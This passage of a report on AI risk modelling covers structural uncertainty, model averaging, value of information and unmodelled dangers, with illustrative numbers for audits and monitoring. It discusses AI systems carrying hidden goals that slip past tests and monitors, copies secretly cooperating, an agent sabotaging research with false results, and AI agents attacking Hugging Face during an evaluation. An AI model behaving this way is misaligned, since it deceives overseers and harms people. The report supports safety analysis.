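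An upper bound on the risk can sometimes be useful even when part of the model is wrong. In the illustrative event tree, only 12 deployments in a thousand get past monitoring. If the steps up to that point are right, the risk per deployment cannot exceed 0.012, even if the later steps are badly modelled.

### Undecided gates in ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH, the model of how a superintelligent AI could seize control, has two gates labelled "AND/OR?" in a part about giving such an AI safe goals. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the AI before it starts to improve itself: safe goals, goals that stay stable as it changes, openness to further training, and anything else. They could also take measures while it improves. Barrett and Baum did not know whether these measures are alternatives or all necessary.

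If any one of the measures is enough, they fail together only when all of them fail, so the analyst should use an AND gate. For instance, an AI that is open to training may not need safe goals at the start, because people can adjust its goals later. If developers need all the measures, a single failure defeats the whole set, so the analyst should use an OR gate. Safe goals may be no use without stability, for example, because the AI would lose them as it changed.

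Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four built-in measures fails independently with a probability of 0.2, and that developers add them one at a time. A measure that has not yet been added counts as certain to fail. The table shows how much each addition lowers the probability that the group fails.

| Measure added | If the measures are alternatives (AND) | If developers need all four (OR) |
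|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0 |
| Third | 0.032 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.0064 | 0.41 |

If the measures are alternatives, the first does most of the work and the fourth adds almost nothing. If developers need all of them, the fourth is worth 64 times as much as it would be under the AND gate. By comparison, raising every failure probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would change the fourth measure's worth by a factor of no more than three. (The zeros do not mean that the first three measures were a waste. The fourth would be worth nothing without them, and the order is arbitrary, so the credit belongs to the group.)

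The second undecided gate widens the range further. It joins the built-in measures to those that people take while the AI improves itself, and the measures people take might fail half the time. With the same illustrative numbers, the chance that the whole effort fails is 0.0008 if both gates are AND, 0.30 if only the first is OR, 0.50 if only the second is OR, and 0.80 if both are OR. Barrett and Baum suggest computing the model for every combination, perhaps with a probability for each, and they think research that determined whether each gate is AND or OR would be valuable.

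Drouin and colleagues also advise testing related doubts together. For example, recovering outside power and repairing a diesel generator can both restore electricity to a reactor's safety systems. An analyst who doubts how both are modeled should vary the two models together, because the joint effect can be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### Ranking two projects under two structures

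Uncertainty about the risk model's structure can also change which project a funder should choose. The example model assumes that every developer would run the new audit. A rival, the outsider model, has the same illustrative total of 0.006 for the average deployment, but nearly all the harm comes from developers who run no audits. Developers who would run the audit account for 0.00014 of the total, those who monitor their systems but run no audits for 0.00186, and those who do neither for 0.004.

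A funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same and are certain to work. One delivers the audit, which misses three in ten of the hidden goals that got past the tests. The other halves D, the chance that monitoring misses a harmful act.

| Model | Total risk | Saved by the audit | Saved by halving D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 0.006 | 0.0035 | 0.003 |
| Outsider model | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

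The 0.0035 in the first row comes from the formula for a new safeguard. In the outsider model, the audit removes 70% of 0.00014, and better monitoring removes half of the 0.002 that passes through monitors.

Let $p$ be the probability that the example model is right. The audit has the higher expected saving if

$$0.0035p + 0.0001(1-p) > 0.003p + 0.001(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above 9/14, or about 0.64. The funder needs to be well over half confident in the example model because the audit leads by only 0.0005 there and trails by 0.0009 in the outsider model.

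Measuring the audit's miss probability more precisely would not help much with this choice. In the example model, the audit remains the better choice as long as it misses fewer than four in ten hidden goals. In the outsider model, even a perfect audit would save only 0.00014. However, people can sometimes change which structure holds. A law that required audits before release would mean that outsiders were audited too, and the project might then regain much of its value.

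### Averaging models and comparing them

The simplest kind of model averaging multiplies each model's answer by the probability of that model. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006), in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models*, recommend a version in which the analyst writes the structural doubt into the model as a parameter. For the funder, this would be an event such as "most harm comes from developers who run no audits", with a probability of $1-p$. The analyst can then calculate how much the doubt matters, as with any other event. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* extends the idea to all the structural choices in a model. It reports that analysts who evaluate medical treatments usually explore these choices only informally, as alternative scenarios.

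Importance scores are ratios, so averaging them requires care. In the variant of the example model where every hidden goal that fools the tests also fools the monitors, the illustrative total risk is 0.026, and hidden goals account for 96 per cent of it. In the outsider model, the audit could reach only 2 per cent of the risk. With equal weights, the two FV scores average 0.49. The correct figure is 0.79, which the analyst gets by averaging the risks across the two models before dividing.

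Reactor engineers seldom use weights, according to Drouin and colleagues, who name as exceptions an NRC risk study from 1990 and a method for evaluating earthquake hazards. Engineers usually build one model and then check whether any credible alternative would change the decision. They can skip the check if there is a consensus model, meaning one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and has been widely adopted by the relevant people. A model counts as a consensus model only for a particular use, because its limitations may matter for one purpose and not for another. AI risk modellers have no consensus models, so they would have to check the alternatives.

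Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in 2026 were moving towards agreement that the field should expect to need several models. One reason is that different questions call for different models. A model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold should be clearest near the threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards should capture how each one reduces risk. Also, comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models, and in weather forecasting a weighted combination has given better-calibrated probabilities than the raw collection of forecasts.

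Jackson and colleagues think agreement between models may matter more than accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still put the same safeguard first, which is enough for a funder who only has to choose a safeguard. For example, the variant in which monitors are useless against hidden goals has a total more than four times that of the example model, but the audit would still save more than halving the monitors' miss rates (0.0175 compared with 0.013).

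The outsider model is the opposite case, since it matches the example model's total but reverses its ranking. Modellers who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that their results were robust.

Agreement among models on a ranking is also weak evidence if they share the assumption that produced it. The example model and its variant both assume that every developer would run the audit. Ten more models with that assumption might all rank the audit first, but the funder would learn nothing more about the outsiders from them.

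### What it is worth to know the structure

Suppose the funder gives the example model a probability of 0.6. The expected savings are 0.00214 for the audit and 0.0022 for better monitoring, so the funder narrowly chooses monitoring. If the funder could learn beforehand which model was right, the choice would be the audit under the example model and monitoring under the outsider model. The expected saving would be

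$$0.6 \times 0.0035 + 0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0025$$

which is 0.0003 higher. Decision analysts call this gain the expected value of perfect information. It is largest, at 0.00032, when the probability is 0.64 and the projects look equally good. At a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.00009, because the funder would probably choose correctly anyway.

At the illustrative price of $100 million per harm, a gain of 0.0003 is worth $30,000 per deployment, or $30 million over a thousand deployments. This is the most that any study of the structure could be worth for this choice, and an imperfect study is worth less. A survey of developers that identified the right model four times in five would yield a gain of 0.00017. The survey would be worth nothing to a funder who could afford both projects and wanted both under either model.

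An analyst can also ask which part of a single model is worth improving. In *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) assume that modellers can rarely be certain their model is the true one. They add a correction to each step of the model for the difference between what the step produces and the true value. The analyst judges how large each correction might be and calculates the value of knowing it. Strong and Oakley developed this method for health economics, where models predict the costs and benefits of treatments. Strong's earlier thesis, *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (2012), argued that people can judge the error in one step more easily than the error in the final answer.

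The example model assumes that every system whose hidden goal gets past the tests attempts something harmful, which puts the probability of such an act at 0.05. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that only one such system in five acts on its goal, which would make the correct probability 0.01. At 0.01, the audit saves 0.0007 and halving D saves 0.001, so the ranking reverses. Averaged over both possibilities, the audit still has the higher expected saving, 0.0027 against 0.0024 for halving D. Knowing beforehand which probability is correct would raise the expected saving by 0.3 × 0.0003, or 0.00009.

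The other assumption is that an act the monitors catch does no serious damage. If one in twenty caught acts did serious damage, the total risk would rise from 0.006 to 0.0084. The audit's saving would rise to 0.0049, and the saving from halving D would fall to 0.0027, because catching an act would no longer always prevent serious damage. The audit would still rank first, so learning this would be worth nothing to the funder, even though the total would rise by 40 per cent. It would, however, change the decision of a company that refused to release any system with a risk above 0.008.

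Strong and Oakley treat the value of knowing all the corrections together as a rough upper limit on the value of improving the model. It is rough because a better model may remove only part of the error, and because the limit depends on the analyst's judgement of how wrong each step could be.

### Weights with no data behind them

The funder's 0.6 is a guess, and a critic of averaging can fairly ask where it came from. Weather forecasters can weight their models by how well each one predicted past weather, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no past catastrophes to check against, and near misses are poorly documented, according to Jackson and colleagues. Strong raises the same problem in health economics, where nobody usually observes the total costs and effects of every option. Experts could supply the weights instead, but Strong doubts this is feasible because it is unclear how anyone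 would weight competing computer models.

In the illustrative case, even a good record of how often harm occurred would not change the weights on the two models, because both predict six harms in a thousand deployments. Data on where near misses happen and how many developers say they would run the audit would be more useful. A funder can collect both before any catastrophe.

The funder also doesn't need an exact weight, because the ranking depends only on whether $p$ is above 0.64. A funder who is sure that $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5 can choose monitoring. If the credible range is 0.5 to 0.8, the ranking is uncertain, but a misjudged weight loses little in expectation. Choosing the audit when $p$ should be 0.5 loses an expected 0.0002, and choosing monitoring when it should be 0.8 loses 0.00022, each about a tenth of the saving. A funder who rejected weights might compare the worst outcomes.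 Monitoring can turn out at most 0.0005 worse than the audit, while the audit can turn out 0.0009 worse than monitoring.

### When no listed model is right

Averaging assumes that one of the listed models is correct, because it divides all the probability among them. The correct model may instead combine features of several. With the gates in ASI-PATH, for example, developers might need stable goals together with either safe goals or openness to training.

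If each of these three measures again fails with an illustrative probability of 0.2, this mixed arrangement fails 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for an AND gate over the three and 49 per cent for an OR gate. Both gates treat the three measures alike, but in the mixed arrangement perfecting stability would lower the chance of failure by 19 percentage points, while perfecting either of the others would lower it by 3. A weighted average of the AND and OR results might match the mixed arrangement's overall probability of failure, but it would still give the three measures equal importance.

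An analyst who notices this can also draw the mixed tree, which takes little work for a small model. Goldstein and Vernon distinguish internal discrepancy, which researchers can assess by experimenting on the model itself, from external discrepancy, which they cannot assess this way. Redrawing the gates and recomputing assesses internal discrepancy. Structures that nobody has thought to list are a source of external discrepancy and need other methods.

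### When an average hides the disagreement

At a probability of 0.6, the funder's expected savings from the two projects differ by only 0.00006, but the two models disagree much more about harm that neither project would reduce. If the outsider model is right, two thirds of the harm comes from developers who neither audit nor monitor. A third project might persuade half of those developers, measured by the harm they cause, to use monitors that miss one harmful act in five. It would save 0.0016 in the outsider model, more than either of the other projects, and nothing in the example model, which has no such developers.

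With a weight of 0.4 on the outsider model, the third project's expected saving is 0.00064, so it ranks last when the models are averaged. But having it as an option raises the value of learning the structure before choosing from 0.0003 to 0.00054, because the funder then has a much better choice if the outsider model turns out to be right. It may therefore be sensible to pay for the survey before choosing a project, especially if the money cannot be recovered once committed.

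Averaging across models is more dangerous in decisions about release. Suppose a company gives a probability of 0.9 to the example model and 0.1 to the variant in which hidden goals that fool the tests also fool the monitors. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.026 = 0.008, which just meets the illustrative limit. But the risk is comfortably within the limit if the example model is right and more than three times the limit if the variant is right. This uncertainty does not average out over many deployments, because the same structure applies to all of them. A thousand releases would lead to about six harms or about 26, and the company would find out which only as the harms occurred.

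Drouin and colleagues would not base the decision on the average. Under their rule, if any credible alternative gives a result that exceeds or comes close to the limit, the uncertainty is key to the decision and the plant's owner has to address it. The owner can change the proposal, refine the analysis, add compensating measures, or monitor performance after the change. The AI company could refine its analysis by testing its monitors on planted goals that its earlier tests had missed.

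## Dangers the model leaves out

Redrawing gates and weighting rival structures both only include dangers that somebody has already thought of. If nobody has thought of a chain of events, it is missing from every structure, and a safeguard that would break it gets no credit for doing so. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios covers enough of the risk. Coverage is only partial even for cyberattacks, where modellers have good catalogues to work from.

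### Credit above the ceiling

The ceiling $fR$ of a bounding estimate limits only the harm that the model contains. Suppose that the chains missing from the example model carry a further 0.004 of risk per deployment, so that the true total is 0.010, and that the audit could stop half of that. (These numbers are as illustrative as the rest.) Let $U$ be the unmodelled risk and $g$ the fraction of it that the new safeguard could stop. If the miss probability is the same for modelled and unmodelled chains, the saving is

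$$(fR + gU)(1-q) = (0.005 + 0.002) \times 0.7 = 0.0049$$

instead of 0.0035. A perfect audit would save 0.007, which is more than all the risk in the example model. Even an imperfect audit beats the old ceiling of 0.005 if it misses fewer than two in seven of the chains it could stop.

The difference affects which projects a manager can reject without estimating $q$. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a perfect audit paid for itself after 67 deployments, so a manager who expected only 50 could reject it whatever the value of $q$. With the extra 0.002, a perfect audit saves $700,000 per deployment, or $500,000 after its running cost of $200,000, so the $20 million of research pays for itself after 40 deployments. The manager would now have to estimate $q$ before rejecting the audit. At $q = 0.3$, it would take 69 deployments to pay for itself, so the manager might still turn it down.

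Using one value of $q$ overstates the audit's benefit. Researchers measure miss rates on goals they have planted, and dangers that nobody has imagined probably resemble those goals less than the modelled dangers do. If the audit missed 65 per cent of the unmodelled chains within its reach, those chains would add 0.0007 to the saving instead of 0.0014.

An analyst who counts unmodelled risk when valuing one project has to count it for all of them. In the example model, the audit reduces risk by 0.0005 more than halving D, the chance that monitoring misses a harmful act. But if the missing chains also have to get past the monitors, halving D reduces risk by 0.003 in the modelled chains and 0.002 in the others, a total of 0.005, which is slightly more than the audit's reduction.

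### Where the figures could come from

Analysts know about some of the gaps in a risk model. Reactor owners who lack a detailed fire model use a rough one to scale up their risk estimates, and an AI modeller could make a similar rough estimate for several copies of a system acting together. For gaps nobody knows about, the only evidence is how often earlier models turned out to be incomplete.

Using that evidence raises a logical puzzle. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, show that under the standard logic of belief and awareness, a person cannot believe that there are propositions of which they are unaware. They argue that someone with limited powers of reasoning can still find support for the idea by induction, from their own past surprises and from seeing what other people overlook. Steele and Stefánsson add, in their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, that experience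 indicates where surprises are most likely, namely in novel and complex situations such as those involving radical new technology.

A record of surprises can be turned into a number. Suppose reviewers found that 4 in 10 past serious incidents had followed a path absent from the risk models that people had drawn up beforehand. If the same share $s$ applied to future harm, the modelled risk would be only 60 per cent of the total, and

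$$U = R\,\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.006 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.004$$

This is the figure assumed above, but ten incidents are weak support for it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for $s$ runs from 0.12 to 0.74, which puts $U$ between 0.0008 and 0.017. Data on incidents are also hard to collect. Jackson and colleagues report that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures, and that many incident records omit which AI capabilities played a part.

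The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by AI agents in a cyber evaluation run by OpenAI, shows how reviewers might have to classify an incident. The leading quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks start from a human attacker, and Jackson and colleagues point out that older cybersecurity frameworks do not account for AI systems that act as attackers. The models probably contained many of the later steps, since catalogues of attack techniques describe how intruders get into a network, but they did not include an AI system starting the attack or agents cooperating. Other writers had already described in words how AI systems might evade safeguards, so modellers knew about this gap and had not filled it. The example model would also have left out the incident because it counts harm only from deployment and treats testing as a safeguard, whereas this harm began during a test.

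A record of deployments without serious harm can set an upper limit on the risk the model leaves out. If a company had made 200 comparable deployments without serious harm, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the total risk was below 0.015 per deployment, and therefore that $U$ was below 0.009. Unmodelled dangers ten times as large as the modelled ones would be inconsistent with that limit. The limit does not carry over to much more capable systems, which worry people most.

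Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency test called Awareness Reflection. If a person can list the estimates they might hold after becoming aware of new possibilities, and trusts those later judgements, their current estimate should equal the average of those estimates. Suppose an analyst expects that a year's search for missing chains is equally likely to find nothing, leaving the illustrative total at 0.006, or to raise it to 0.014. Today's estimate should then be 0.010, and reporting 0.006 leaves out an increase the analyst expects. The analyst must still estimate the 0.014 by some other method, and the test covers only dangers that they expect somebody to find.

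The assumption that the audit could stop half of the missing risk also needs support. An interpretability audit looks for dangerous goals, whatever route those goals might take to harm. It could therefore stop chains missing from the model that begin with a hidden goal, but not those that begin with an ordinary error or a malicious user. Reviewers could count how many of the incidents that surprised modellers began with a hidden goal. If five out of ten did, the confidence interval for $g$ would run from 0.19 to 0.81, and the extra saving at $q = 0.3$ from 0.0005 to 0.0023. Even the lower saving is worth having, but it is only a seventh of what the audit saves inside the model.

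### Revising the model after a discovery

When somebody finds a missing chain, the analyst has to decide what to do with the old probabilities. Bayesian updating, the usual account of learning from evidence, does not cover this case because it assumes that a person starts with a complete list of possibilities and uses evidence to make some more or less likely. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives Columbus as a counterexample to that assumption. He could allow for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but he could not have included an unknown continent.

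Their rule is that old possibilities keep their relative likelihoods. If $A$ and $B$ are two possibilities that a person already recognised, and $P$ and $P^{+}$ are the person's probabilities before and after a discovery, then

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Adding the new possibility lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about choice, mainly that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which actions are being considered.

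Suppose a red team finds a chain with an illustrative risk of 0.004 that bypasses the behavioural tests. Under the rule, the hidden-goal route remains five times as likely as the route through ordinary error. Nearly all the probability for the new chain comes from deployments that would have gone well, so the hidden-goal route falls only from 0.005 to 0.00498. The total rises to about 0.010, which lowers T's FV from 0.83 to 0.5 and its RRW from 6 to 2. Better tests would still reduce risk by almost exactly as much as before, since T's Birnbaum score barely changes. A manager who funds projects above an FV cut-off might drop the tests because of a discovery unrelated to how well they work.

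The audit's score can fall while its value rises. If the audit could stop half of the new chain, its FV would fall from 0.83 to 0.7, but its saving would rise from 0.0035 to 0.0049.

The rule fixes only the ratios. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) stress that it does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. Without such an assumption, the 0.004 has to come from evidence about the new chain.

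A more serious objection is that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine a man whose partner says she is working late. He then sees her go into his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise party. Because this would explain the evidence that had favoured an affair, he becomes less confident of an affair relative to an ordinary friendship, although both were on his original list.

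The same could happen to the example model. Suppose the estimate for M, the chance of a hidden goal, rested partly on puzzling logs that looked like attempts at concealment. If the new chain is a software fault that also garbles logs, there is less reason to suspect hidden goals. M might fall from 0.10 to 0.05, which would lower the hidden-goal route to 0.0025 and T's FV to 0.33. But if the new chain involves copies of a system secretly cooperating, hidden goals are probably more common than the analyst had thought. If M rose to 0.2, T's FV would be 0.67. Karni and Vierø's rule gives 0.5, which is right only if discovering the new chain gives no evidence about the old ones.

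Defenders of the rule could split such cases into two steps, in which the person first adds the new possibility without changing the old ratios and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that would count as learning. They accept the rule only for pairs of old possibilities on which the new one has no bearing. In Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), a person instead first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to cover it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original rule so that a discovery can also rule out old possibilities.

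These proposals suggest that after a discovery, a risk analyst should first redraw the tree, then check whether each old event still means what it did, and then ask whether the new chain is evidence about any of them. An old event should keep its probability only if its meaning is unchanged and the new chain is not evidence about it.

The analyst also has to decide how to treat the allowance for dangers still unknown. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to be surprised. They add an outcome that means "none of the above" and give it a probability and a value, which may reflect fear or excitement. Their example is a choice between two drugs, each of which may work, fail or have some unknown long-term effect. People can fully describe only four of the nine combinations of outcomes.

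A discovery can make that allowance smaller or larger. Charting a region of the Earth left fewer regions to find, but discovering atoms and the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. If the analyst had set aside 0.004 for missing chains and the chain the red team found had been left out by oversight, such as a skipped item in a standard catalogue, the allowance might fall to zero and the illustrative total would stay at 0.010. If the find revealed a new type of failure, the allowance might stay at 0.004 and the total would be 0.014.

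### Unknown dangers and unknown safeguards

A funder could pay to search for missing dangers or to develop new safeguards, and economic theory covers the search much better. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the benefit of realising that a state of the world is possible with the benefit of learning which state is actual.

His simplest case can be retold with a safety budget. Suppose one of two dangers will arise, each with probability one half, and that spending the whole budget on the right one prevents 2 units of harm. A manager who knows of only one danger spends everything on it and prevents 1 unit on average. A manager who knows of both, but not which is coming, chooses the plan that does equally well against either, which prevents some amount $\bar{y}$ between 1 and 2. A manager who also knows which is coming prevents 2. So

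$$\text{value of awareness} = \bar{y} - 1 \qquad \text{value of information} = 2 - \bar{y}$$

and the two always add up to 1. If every pound spent against one danger is a pound less against the other, $\bar{y}$ is 1. Knowing about the second danger is then worthless, and knowing which one is coming is worth everything. If one safeguard works against both, $\bar{y}$ is close to 2 and the values are reversed. Looking for overlooked dangers therefore pays best when people can cheaply extend existing defences to cover whatever turns up.

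Quiggin proves the general result for any number of states. If state $s$ has probability $\pi_s$ and the best possible pay-off in it is $y^{*}_s$, the two values add up to

$$\sum_s \pi_s (1-\pi_s)\, y^{*}_s$$

The sum of the value of information and the value of awareness stays constant as long as the best pay-off in each state does not change. But the theorem is about unknown states of the world, and a new safeguard is a new option. Suppose an audit raises $\bar{y}$ from 1 to 1.6 by making it possible to guard against both dangers at once, without improving the best defence against either. The sum stays at 1, but 0.6 of it shifts from information to awareness. If a new safeguard instead improved the best defence against each danger from 2 to 3, the sum would rise to 1.5. The theorem does not give the value of the invention in either case. It does explain why a manager who had heard of only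 one of the dangers could undervalue the audit and see no reason to buy it.

Karni and Vierø distinguish the discovery of new outcomes from the discovery of new actions. For Europeans, syphilis was a new outcome of a familiar activity, while the nuclear chain reaction was a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which were already known. In their framework, a new action divides each old possibility into finer ones rather than adding new ones alongside them. Adding an audit to the example divides the 0.005 of risk from hidden goals into 0.0035 that the audit would have stopped and 0.0015 that it would have missed. The total is unchanged until somebody uses the audit. This works for any safeguard that an analyst can name. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work, and Steele and Stefánsson think that unawareness of one's options needs further study. The theory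 therefore has least to offer on safeguards that nobody has yet conceived, although a broad research programme may be valuable mainly because it produces them.

Information can also harm people who are unaware of something. In standard decision theory, free information never makes a rational person worse off on average, because they can ignore it. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that this can fail for someone with correct beliefs about everything they are aware of, because they misread the information that comes with changes in their own awareness.

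A simpler mechanism could cause the same trouble in the example. Suppose a company refuses to deploy a system when its modelled risk is above 0.005. Without the audit, the illustrative risk is 0.006, so the company does not deploy. With an audit that misses three in ten hidden goals, the modelled risk is 0.0025, and the company deploys. If a chain that the model omits and the audit cannot detect adds 0.004, the real risk is 0.0065, and the audit has led the company to exceed its own limit.

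### Credit without a number

Because estimates of unmodelled risk are so uncertain, some engineers credit safeguards by category instead of by number. An American reactor regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, lets plant owners relax special quality and testing requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. Importance scores from the plant's risk model help identify this equipment, but the process must also consider accident triggers, equipment and operating conditions outside the model. A panel then classifies the equipment, and it must have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The panel can class a part as significant to safety without inventing a probability for it, even if the part is not in the model.

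A similar panel could keep the audit on a list of candidates even if its score is low or undefined. The method would work less well for research than for reactors, where panel members know what each part does and can consult years of operating records. The panel's categories also wouldn't help a funder choose between two projects in the same category.

Defence in depth offers a more discriminating way to credit new safeguards. Engineers use several different layers of protection so that the failure of any one, even for an unforeseen reason, does not lead to harm. The approach also shapes the agenda for AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups research into risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment. This year's edition adds a fourth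 area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

An analyst can test for depth without knowing how likely a surprise is by assuming that one safeguard has failed completely and recalculating the risk. The table shows the results using the example's illustrative numbers for the audit ($q = 0.3$) and for better monitoring that halves D.

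| Safeguard that fails completely | Risk with no new safeguard | Risk with the audit | Risk with better monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| Behavioural tests | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |
| Monitoring | 0.03 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Response | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Audit | not applicable | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The two projects have similar value if everything works as modelled. If the monitors fail completely, the improvement to monitoring is lost with them, while the audit still removes more than half of the risk. This supports the audit without any estimate of $U$. The argument holds only if whatever defeats the monitors does not also defeat the audit. It also covers only surprises that disable a known safeguard, not new routes that avoid all the known safeguards.

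The Precautionary Principle, a rule from environmental policy that favours caution when an activity might do serious but uncertain harm, has a similar justification. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) interpret it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot foresee everything and may face unpleasant surprises. It could justify paying for a layer that no modelled chain requires, but it does not determine how much to pay.

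Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, offer a way to credit research into things nobody can yet do. A fault tree describes how existing parts can fail, whereas a safety case sets out everything that would have to be true for the system to be safe, so missing research appears in it as a claim without support. Jackson and colleagues caution that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihoods, and suggest using risk model results as evidence in them.

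Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published an incomplete safety case of this kind in 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which one AI points out flaws in another's answers so that people can judge work they could not check alone. The argument rests on four claims:

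- the agent has become good at the debate game
- being good at it implies that the agent is mostly honest
- the agent will not become much less honest during use
- the setting can tolerate some errors

The sketch identifies open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was convincing. Repeated interpretability audits during use might provide some of the evidence that the agent stays honest.

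The argument fails if any claim fails, so the value of closing one gap depends on how likely the other claims are to hold, and a list of gaps does not show this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four claims independently has a 0.5 chance of being supportable. Research that raised one of them to 0.9 would raise the chance of a complete argument by 0.05. If one of the other claims had only a 0.05 chance, the same research would add 0.005. A funder should therefore look at the whole argument before paying to close the most attractive gap. The sketch also covers only the danger it was written for, so work on theft or misuse would get no credit.

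### Limits on credit for unmodelled dangers

If research gets credit for preventing dangers that the risk model leaves out, anybody can claim that credit. Supporters of a useless project can say it might prevent a danger nobody has thought of, and no one can prove them wrong.

One remedy is to require a company that says its audit is worth more because the model omits 0.004 of risk to add the same 0.004 to the risk of its own deployments. Counting the omitted risk only when it asks for research money would be inconsistent. In the example, the addition raises the risk from 0.006 to 0.010, above the illustrative release limit of 0.008. The company would have to wait or add other safeguards until the audit was in place, when the risk would be 0.0051 and it could deploy.

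The risk reductions claimed for different projects also have to fit within one total. If ten projects were each credited with preventing half of the missing 0.004, the total would be 0.02, five times the risk there is to prevent. A funder could set one figure for $U$ and have applicants argue for shares of it, allowing for projects that would stop the same chains.

Each claim should explain why the safeguard would work on dangers that its designers have not considered, precisely enough for a test to refute the explanation. For the audit, the reason is that it looks for goals and does not depend on how the system would pursue them. An independent group could test this by inventing new kinds of hidden goals and new routes to harm, keeping them secret from the audit's developers, and counting how many the audit finds. A project that claims only that research is generally useful has nothing to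 test and should get no credit of this kind.

Unmodelled dangers can count against a safeguard as well as for it. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that bred in the water spread yellow fever. Karni and Vierø cite this as an example of an unsuspected link between an action and its result. A new design deserves particular caution because it is a novel situation in Steele and Stefánsson's sense. In the illustrative model, replacing an agent with the non-agentic design lowers the modelled risk of a deployment from 0.006 to 0.002. If the agent also carries 0.004 of unmodelled risk, the switch reduces total risk only if the new design's unmodelled risk is below 0.008. If both carry 0.004, the switch reduces total risk by 0.004, the same as if the analyst had ignored unmodelled dangers.

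Credit of this kind should also expire. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each figure and the evidence for them, and broadly agreed that modellers should revise a model when new evidence appears, not only on a schedule. A much more capable AI system, a new type of attack or the failure of a core assumption would be a reason to revise a model. The same events should prompt a new estimate of $U$ and of every project's share of it. Once a missing chain becomes known, the analyst can add it to the model and should count the audit's effect on it in the ordinary calculation, with a measurable miss probability.
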